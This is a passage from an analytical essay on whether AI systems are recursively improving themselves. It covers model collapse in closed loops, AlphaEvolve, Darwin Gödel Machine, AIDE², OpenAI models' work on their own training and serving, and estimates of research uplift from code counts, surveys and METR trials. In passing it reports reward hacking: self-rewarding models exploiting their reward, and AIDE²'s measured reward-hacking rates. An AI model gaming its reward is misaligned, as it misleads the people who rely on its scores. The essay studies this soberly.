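The second premise has good support. According to the same Scientific American article that quotes Clark, today's systems rely on people to set goals, design experiments and decide which changes count as progress. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation at Stanford on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, is more exact in Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a Der Spiegel article. He says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence, and would break that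 into smaller tasks by itself. Today people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang thinks the larger gap is verification. If a system can't tell whether what it made is any good, it may stop improving itself after one round. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness in two case studies, where agents lacked the judgement for research without a clear measure of success.

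Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. It is true of autonomy, which no company claims to have reached, but not of acceleration or feedback, because AI development can speed up while people steer it, as in Anthropic's argument from incremental work. Chen and colleagues, who set out the sceptical position with some sympathy, point out that none of the sceptics' results limits what AI can achieve under human direction.

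The second premise may also weaken over time. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training stages of a mid-sized model for several weeks with no person in the loop. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching new highs while performance on the outside test stayed flat. It then began to count a high internal score against a candidate, a judgement people would normally make. People had still set the objective and the range of options, and Chen and colleagues distinguish checking a result from the prior problem of choosing what is worth checking, which better checking does little to solve.

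Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, tells Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refinement. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it. Even if he is right about the obstacles, his forecast implies that people may keep choosing the goals for years.

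### Closed loops without fresh input

If people did step out of the process, Salvaggio argues, the fully enclosed system would be like a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, with each pass adding noise until the sound breaks up. He thinks adding more agents wouldn't help much, because they are usually copies of the same trained model and bring little variety.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the objection a mathematical form. Let *Q* be the probabilities with which the current model produces each possible text, and train a successor *R* to predict samples from *Q*. Call the successor's expected loss, which training tries to make small, *L*(*R*). It has two parts:

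$$L(R) = H(Q) + D(Q, R)$$

*H*(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor can't change it. *D*(*Q*, *R*) measures how far *R* departs from *Q*. Its minimum is zero, reached when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

In practice the copy isn't exact. If each generation learns only from *N* samples of the previous one's output, some rare items will be missing from the samples and cannot return. In a simple model of this process, the expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each round, so with 100 samples a round, about 37% is left after 100 rounds. Zenil and colleagues stress that this describes resampling alone, not neural network training in general. But it isolates one mechanism behind model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained on other models' output. *Self-Reference in Large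 Language Models* adds that even a model with perfect knowledge of itself would collapse, because the problem is in the data.

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which models rewarded themselves for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. They improved at first, but with longer training they learned to exploit the reward, and their performance suddenly collapsed. The survey also reports that simply pretraining realistic models on their own text brought no improvement, and that reported gains depended on prompts and filters that people had designed. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) examines loops in which the model writes both the questions and the answers. It argues that these loops can't add information on their own and proposes adding carefully chosen outside samples.

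But the companies don't run closed loops. Their models train on code that has to pass tests, and staff and customers find faults in the results. Automation doesn't have to close the loop either, as Zenil and colleagues themselves insist. A system that runs experiments and reads instruments could work without people and still be corrected by what it observes. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind built in 2017, learned without human games by playing millions of games against itself, and it beat its predecessors. The rules of Go determined who won each game, and the program couldn't change them.

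The amount of outside input can also be small. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes a share of real data into each round, which removes the same share of the remaining error. The total correction over time determines how much error is left. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, although real data by then makes up only about 1% of the mix. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Nobody knows how much outside input real systems need, and Chen and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes optimists who expect an AI to learn new fields mostly from synthetic data, with a little human or real-world data as a check.

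A system can also gain ability without gaining information. The factors of a large number follow from the number itself, but finding them may take an enormous amount of computation. Similarly, a model could work out consequences of information it already has, and no theorem about closed loops rules this out.

Even an outside judge doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), models from the Qwen-2.5 family trained on their own solutions to programming problems while a separate program marked each solution right or wrong. Their performance rose and then collapsed. The paper covers one model family and one training algorithm, and doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. Zenil and colleagues argue that the problem is wider. Go has a fixed rule for winning, but a system that gets better at everything would at some point have to improve its own standards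 of judgement, and something must still be able to prove those standards wrong. The objection is therefore strongest for work that has no reliable outside check, including much of the choosing of research directions, and it doesn't show that the companies' loops must degrade.

### What steady progress can and cannot show

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that Anthropic's evidence showed a helpful technology, not "a great leap". He expected AI to keep progressing but left open whether it would speed up. Sceptics often go further, arguing that no self-improving system exists because one would progress faster than the old trend, and the trend looks steady. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, in 2025 presented improvement that was "slow for now" as a glimpse of systems improving themselves.

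To test both arguments, suppose a capability index rises by 5 points every half-year without a loop. A weak loop makes each half-year's gain 5% larger than the last, and a strong loop makes it 30% larger.

| | No loop | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain after 2 years | 20 points | 21.6 points | 30.9 points |
| Total gain after 5 years | 50 points | 62.9 points | 213 points |

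After two years the weak loop has added 1.6 points, which a different choice of benchmarks could easily hide. The gain is still real, and after ten years the weak loop would have produced 165 points, compared with 100 from ordinary progress. The strong loop would be easy to notice within two years.

Suppose the chance of seeing two years of steady-looking progress is 95% with no loop, 85% with a weak loop and 10% with a strong one. Seeing it then multiplies the odds of a weak loop, compared with no loop, by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.9, so someone who thought the two equally likely should hardly change their mind. It multiplies the odds of a strong loop by about 0.1. Steady progress is therefore decent evidence against a strong loop that has been running for a while, but almost no evidence about a weak or recent one, so the sceptics' argument proves less than it seems to. Zuckerberg's argument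 fails because steady progress is a little more likely without a loop and so can't be evidence for one.

Two things make the trend even harder to interpret. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. If each round requires building a new model and that takes six months, two years contain only four rounds. Steady progress could also hide a large contribution from AI. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the pace. In that case, progress would slow if AI stopped helping.

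### Who has to prove what

Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* speaks of "an absence of evidence" that today's models iterate upon themselves. It grants that nobody can rule out self-improving AI, but says the same is true of many things, which is why people wait for telltale signs. That is a fair answer to a company that says the process has begun. If OpenAI says it sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, it has to offer evidence that would be unlikely without such a process, and steady gains or a growing share of AI-written code are not enough. By OpenAI's own definition, it would have to show a speed-up and AI's contribution to it. Anyone who means a loop would have to show more, and Turing Post rightly asks whether the gains make the next round of research more effective.

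Waiting for evidence is a weaker basis for predicting that nothing will happen. Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, argues that no evidence can decide in advance between a recursive loop and a plateau, so the advice to let the data guide us assumes that the data will clearly favour one outcome. A sceptic needs no evidence to say only that nobody has shown a loop, but saying that the loop will fizzle out is a forecast and has to be defended like any other. Naam and Lambert accept this and give reasons that others can check. Naam also writes that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

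The standard of evidence is different again for precautions. In its June essay, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The case for having that option depends on how likely a loop is, how much harm it could do and how burdensome the preparation would be, so it doesn't require proof that a loop has started. Giansiracusa rejects the proposal because he thinks the companies would never slow down.

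## AI systems that have improved parts of their own code or training

Several teams have published tests of component improvement, the second of the five claims. In some, the AI system rewrote the code that trains or runs models. In others it rewrote its own scaffold, and in a few it helped train the model itself.

### Faster code for training and running models

The best-known case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models and announced in May 2025. It searches for better algorithms by a kind of breeding, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail:

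1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and scores it.
2. AlphaEvolve takes some earlier versions from its database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator scores the new version, promising versions go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

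Google used this loop on a kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. The kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by cutting them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks the size. The score was the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The mathematical operation stayed fixed, so a bad proposal could slow the kernel but couldn't make its answers wrong. The team collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users, searched on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

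Together, the two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time. Even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve can't repeat this gain many times by speeding up the same kernel.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A simulator based on past workloads scored the candidates. After the rollout, the winning rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise have sat idle. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention, a kernel for the Transformer's core computation, by 32%, and human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's TPU chips,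 but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that, a year on, the company was regularly using the agent to design TPUs. The agent had also found better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard from fast memory, in two days instead of months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, but it reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain is so much bigger than Gemini's 1% probably because Google's experts had already tuned their code heavily.

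OpenAI has reported larger gains, though in running models rather than training them. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex studied weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among a chip's computing cores. The system had previously split requests into a fixed number of pieces. The new rules made the model generate text over 20% faster.

Three months later, the next model did more of the work itself. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote the kernels it runs on. These rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements lowered the cost of serving users by 20%. OpenAI checked the kernels with software built to test their correctness.

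GPT-5.6 Sol also improved its own draft model, a small network that guesses the next few fragments of text so that the large model can check them all at once instead of producing them one by one. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then launched the training and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15%. Designing experiments and managing a training run is much closer to research than tuning a kernel. But OpenAI doesn't say how much its engineers contributed or what they could have achieved in the same time without the model.

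These savings could help develop the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of attempts, and research agents also need computing power, so more efficient text generation could help with both. OpenAI gives no figure for either effect.

### What small gains add up to

Suppose that every round of improvement cuts training time by 1%. The next round then takes 0.99 times as long, so it runs 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as fast. Doubling the speed means halving the time, which takes *n* rounds, where

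$$0.99^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 69$$

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's gains so far "moderate" and say the feedback loops take "on the order of months". If each round cut training time by 1%, doubling training speed would take 69 rounds, or more than 34 years at six months a round. If rounds consisted only of training, each would be 1% shorter than the last, and the doubling would still take 25 years.

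The answer depends heavily on the size of the gain. A system that got 20% faster every round would double its speed in four rounds, and OpenAI's gains are about that size. But they are difficult to repeat because they came from different components, and each component has a limit, as Gemini's kernel does, so the easy savings may be gone after a few rounds.

Even 69 successful rounds wouldn't prove that each improvement helps produce the next, because a team of engineers that found a 1% saving every time would produce the same curve. Faster training would have to be the reason later gains came sooner or got larger. Tests on mathematical problems provide some evidence for part of this process. AlphaEvolve did better in them when it used stronger models, so a better Gemini should make a better AlphaEvolve. The step from faster training to a better Gemini is weaker, because a 1% saving in training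 time allows very little improvement in Gemini.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so a coding agent can edit its own. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presented an agent that did this to become cheaper, faster and better at benchmarks. The hope was that an agent that was better at coding would also make better edits to itself, so the gains would compound.

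The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared a month later, tested that hope directly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used experiments instead. Jeff Clune, one of the optimists about self-improving AI, is a co-author.

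The system started with a simple agent made up of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools for running commands and editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and picks one as a parent in each round, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then attempts a small set of programming tasks, and a larger set if it does well. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, including those with mediocre scores.

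After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that part of the improvement came from fitting those 50 tasks, but that most of it was real.

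The changes were mundane. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single piece of text, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The changes also worked with other models. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. In one version, the original agent made all the edits instead of the improved agents. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version kept no archive and always built on the latest agent, so a single bad change made later progress harder. The full system could recover from such changes. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents.

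The version with a fixed editor is the most interesting test of the feedback claim, because it comes close to changing only the improver. The improved agents were apparently better at making improvements. But the experiment was small, and coding is an unusually favourable case because editing a coding agent is a coding task. An AI that got better at writing kernels wouldn't necessarily get better at choosing research directions.

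Even for coding agents, it is uncertain whether higher benchmark scores lead to better self-modifications. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that they do in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid relying on this assumption by also editing its own improvement procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive, and the underlying model never changed. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

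A case from September 2026 comes closer to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI with one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed dollar budget to improve code, for example to train a more accurate model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it earns a higher average grade on data that the research agent never sees. The models stayed fixed throughout, with Gemini 3 Flash in the research agent and Claude Opus 4.7 in the second agent.

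The system ran by itself for eight days, proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. Those seven raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. On a separate set of tasks, its rate of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task intends) was 32%, compared with 55% for the starting agent. Two further runs also made progress, but kept only two and four rewrites.

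This is good evidence of component improvement. The fixed budget means that extra compute can't explain the gain, and the new benchmarks make it unlikely that the agent had merely been tuned to the test. It is much weaker evidence of feedback, because in the main run the staff's own agent did all the editing and was not itself improved. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents as the editor, and it produced further improvements. But the results were too noisy, and repeat runs too expensive, to tell whether it was a better editor than the staff's agent.

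The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-editing agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. The researchers it describes, including some from the chip company NVIDIA, propose a method for overcoming this limit.

### Changes to the model itself

All these agents left the parameters of the underlying model unchanged, but at least one system has modified its own. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edited them directly. It improved in eight successive rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen maths problems. Smaller models either gained nothing from the method or got worse, so the result is still experimental.

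GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, is a frontier model that worked on its own development, though its work fed back into the model much less directly. OpenAI says that researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns in it and propose fixes. Engineers used the model to adapt its scaffold, find bugs in how the software assembled the model's input, and work out why the system was reusing so little of its earlier computation. During the launch, the model also adjusted the number of chips in use to match traffic.

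GPT-5.3-Codex also helped with evaluation. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn, so GPT-5.3-Codex devised simple text searches to count things like clarifying questions and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. A data scientist also used it to analyse odd results from early testing.

So early versions helped make the later ones, but OpenAI published no measure of how much. It doesn't describe any automatic scoring of the model's suggestions, so presumably people decided which ones to adopt. The announcement says the model ran 25% faster for users, but OpenAI credits infrastructure improvements and doesn't say whether the model made them.

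### Why better components do not prove feedback

The second claim is true, because AI systems have improved parts of what they run on. The best evidence is AlphaEvolve's kernel and AIDE², where the researchers compared the result with experts' work and tested it on cases the search hadn't used. OpenAI's serving gains are larger and more recent, but the company gave less detail about how it measured them. GPT-5.3-Codex is better evidence of assistance than of component improvement.

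The fourth claim, feedback, also requires the improver to get better, and most of the cases stop before that point.

| Case | What got better | What made the changes | Did the improver get better too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini's training speed | Gemini models and a search program | Only through later Gemini models, by an unmeasured amount |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost and efficiency of running the model | The model, working with OpenAI's staff | It got cheaper to run, with no reported gain in research skill |
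| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | The agents themselves | Apparently yes, at editing coding agents |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | An agent built by people | Too noisy to tell |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Parts of its training and scaffold | Early versions and OpenAI's staff | Not measured |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the partial exception. It shows that some feedback is possible in a small system with a clear score, but not that the feedback is strong enough to keep raising the pace of improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that systems have improved how they make later changes in limited settings, but that nobody has established that self-improvement reliably accelerates. The most useful next experiment may be to have each improved agent take over as the editor, with enough repeat runs to distinguish better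 editing from luck. Weco could afford to run this experiment only on a small scale.

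## Whether code counts and staff surveys show faster research

Nobody can time research the way engineers time a piece of training code before and after a change, so companies that want to show that AI speeds up their staff count the code people produce or ask them how much more they get done. Anthropic has published the best-known figures of both kinds. These figures are evidence about uplift, but how good they are depends on what extra code is worth to a researcher and how well people judge their own speed.

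### What Anthropic counted and what it asked

In its June essay, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Merging adds a change to the shared code, so the figure leaves out a lot of scripts and experimental code. Company leaders who include those have put Claude's share at 90% or more. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative estimate because its software doesn't recognise every line Claude wrote, and because other programs, rather than people, generated some of the remaining lines.

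Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so using any earlier year would give much the same result. Most of the rise is recent. Kwa puts output at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity, not quality. It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding.

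In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded whole projects that people take on only because AI makes them easy. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

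*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal October polls on the messaging service Slack, in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. The average answer was that the strongest model available inside the company had sped up their own work about twelvefold. That is three times the March figure, but it rests on much weaker evidence, which METR treated as very loose, according to Brinsa. The March and October polls also differ in question, method and model, so they don't show that uplift tripled between those months.

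### What faster coding does to the whole job

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 hours of other work and 4 hours of coding, so the researcher finishes it about 1.56 times as fast (100/64). Even if coding took no time, the other 60 hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed about 1.67 times (100/60). This is Amdahl's law applied to one person's work. By this reckoning, a coding tool could double a researcher's speed only if coding took up more than half of the time to begin with.

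But the calculation assumes that the researcher does the same project as before, with the same amount of code. In practice, people shift towards work that has become quicker to do. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that coding up a single idea once took a day or two, so colleagues left some experiments undone, whereas now they test far more ideas. Anthropic describes a more extreme case, in which Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were presumably useful, but they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, or somebody would have done them earlier.

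How much the shift helps depends on how useful the extra code is. If our researcher still spends 40 of every 100 hours on code, they produce ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else. Under the formula Kwa uses, output then rises by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. If extra code is useless without more of the other work, the gain falls back to a factor of 1.56.

Anthropic's code count helps to choose between these possibilities. If researchers needed code only in a fixed proportion to their other work, the volume of code could have grown only as much as their work as a whole, which is at most 1.67 times in this example, but it grew eightfold. So either much of the extra code was worth having, or Anthropic's engineers have merged a lot of code that does little for research.

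### Kwa's argument for more than a doubling

Kwa argued in July 2026 that most of it was worth having, and that eight times the code implies more than twice the research output per person. His simplest version makes four assumptions:

- A line of code today is as useful as a line from before 2025.
- Researchers spent half of their time coding before AI.
- They divide their time between coding and other work in the way that produces the most research.
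- AI gives no help with anything except code.

The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

That formula builds in a particular view of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution and write it σ. When σ is zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is large, either can replace the other. The simple formula sets σ at 1, and Kwa checked what happens at other values. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, *M* the growth in code output, β the old share of time spent on coding and *U* the uplift, then

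$$U = \big[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\big]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting *M* at 8 and β at one half gives these results:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

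The uplift barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers have moved most of their time away from coding, so producing eight times the code would require AI to make coding enormously faster. That frees a lot of time for everything else. If σ is high, they have moved much more of their time into coding, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to explain the volume. Kwa points out that the close match is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when code output grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, which is near Anthropic's figure.

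He also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which seems realistic. The uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. His overall guess is about 2.5.

The weak point is the assumption that new lines are as good as old ones. AI may simply write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa uses a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial that it writes 1.83 times as many lines, which leaves a real increase of about 4.4 times and an uplift of between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. His examples from METR include diagramming every dependency in a project and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Or they may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa doubts that even together these effects reduce the uplift to well below two. One reason is that the line count kept rising after AI was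 already writing most of the code, when extra wordiness should have mattered less.

The result also depends on the share of time spent on coding, which Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary. The simple formula gives 2.3 for a share of 40% and 1.87 for 30%, before any discount for wordiness. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as productive, his estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

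Kwa presents all this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. A reader raises a central objection under his post on the forum LessWrong, describing a workplace that now tests more product ideas in code, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. If research works like that, researchers are writing more code and running more experiments but making hardly any more useful discoveries.

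His conclusion is at least compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. An uplift of 2.83 makes research progress only about 1.77 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, which Kwa uses.

### From code to finished software

Studies outside the AI companies can track what happens to code after it is written. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer produced 44.3 a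 month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Anthropic reports a similar share of AI-written code alongside eight times the volume, though the units differ.

Even the doubling overstates AI's effect. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month, the gain was 1.46 times, because part of the rise had also occurred among those coworkers. Using two stricter statistical methods, they estimated that adopting AI brought average gains of only about 14% and 18%, though they think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Anthropic's eightfold figure compares different years without any such adjustment.

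The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the company had to undo changes no more often than before. But review came under strain. Each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers did more of the work instead. He and colleagues found no sign of worse code on their rough measures but did not measure what the added code was worth.

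Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring that. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the software-hosting site. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. For developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work unattended, lines of code rose 17.3-fold. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

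In one of their intermediate results, agents that edit code alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, to 8.4 times the old volume. That is very close to Anthropic's figure, but releases rose by only 20%.

The gains shrink further when measured by use. Demirer and colleagues found more new products overall across four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but no rise in how much people used them in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them; the data don't show which.

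A release isn't a research result, and an experiment inside a laboratory doesn't need to win customers. The data also leave out most internal company software, which is what Anthropic's engineers write, so they don't show that Anthropic's uplift is 1.2. But Demirer and colleagues also estimated σ at 0.25. They measured it between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which isn't quite what Kwa's σ describes. If a value that low held for research, then under Kwa's own equations AI would have to make an hour of coding about 270 times as productive, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on coding. That is hard to believe, and it would be more likely that many of the new lines are worth much less than the old ones. Kwa's result is robust to σ only if the new and old lines are comparable.

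### Belief and measurement

None of these studies directly shows what the same people would have done without AI. A randomised trial can, and METR ran one in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they already worked on. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use it. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a task in two.

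Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. Beforehand, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The measured slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, fewer than half had used the main editing tool before, and they knew their projects so well, after five years on average, that an assistant could add little. The gap between belief and measurement is harder to dismiss. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast but were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold estimate would shrink to about 2.7, which is still a lot. But there is no good reason to expect the same error. The staff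 may judge better if they have a year of daily practice, or worse because their employer sells the tool.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

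METR believes the true gain was larger, because so many developers avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

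The missing tasks probably can't be recovered from the data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the results and found a speed-up of 6% overall and a still modest 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. These figures don't cover the tasks that people never submitted, which matter most for the argument.

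### What a fourfold uplift would mean

Greenblatt doubted the survey figure as soon as it appeared in April. He explained why in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, on the blog of an AI safety organisation. His first complaint was that nobody outside could tell what the number meant. "Four times as productive" could mean any of these:

- AI helps as much as if every employee could do four hours of work, of every kind, in each hour.
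- It helps as much as if the company had four times as many equally skilled employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is the strongest, because faster employees are worth more than extra ones, who have to coordinate and can't do in parallel what has to happen in sequence. The last is weaker still, because last week's work includes things people did only because AI made them easy. The 800 bug fixes would count as an enormous speed-up on that measure and a small one on the first. The wording Anthropic published in June excludes projects people wouldn't otherwise have taken on, but respondents could still count extra code within their usual projects.

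Greenblatt then worked out what the strongest meaning, a fourfold speed-up of labour, would imply. By his rule, research on better methods would be 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. An uplift of about 5.3 would be enough to double it. Yet Anthropic had written that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about forty. These figures are compatible only if Anthropic has a very different model of research, or if the survey measured something much looser than the speed of labour. Greenblatt suspected that the survey mostly captured a mood. His own guess at the uplift was about 1.55, and he thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than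 to 4.

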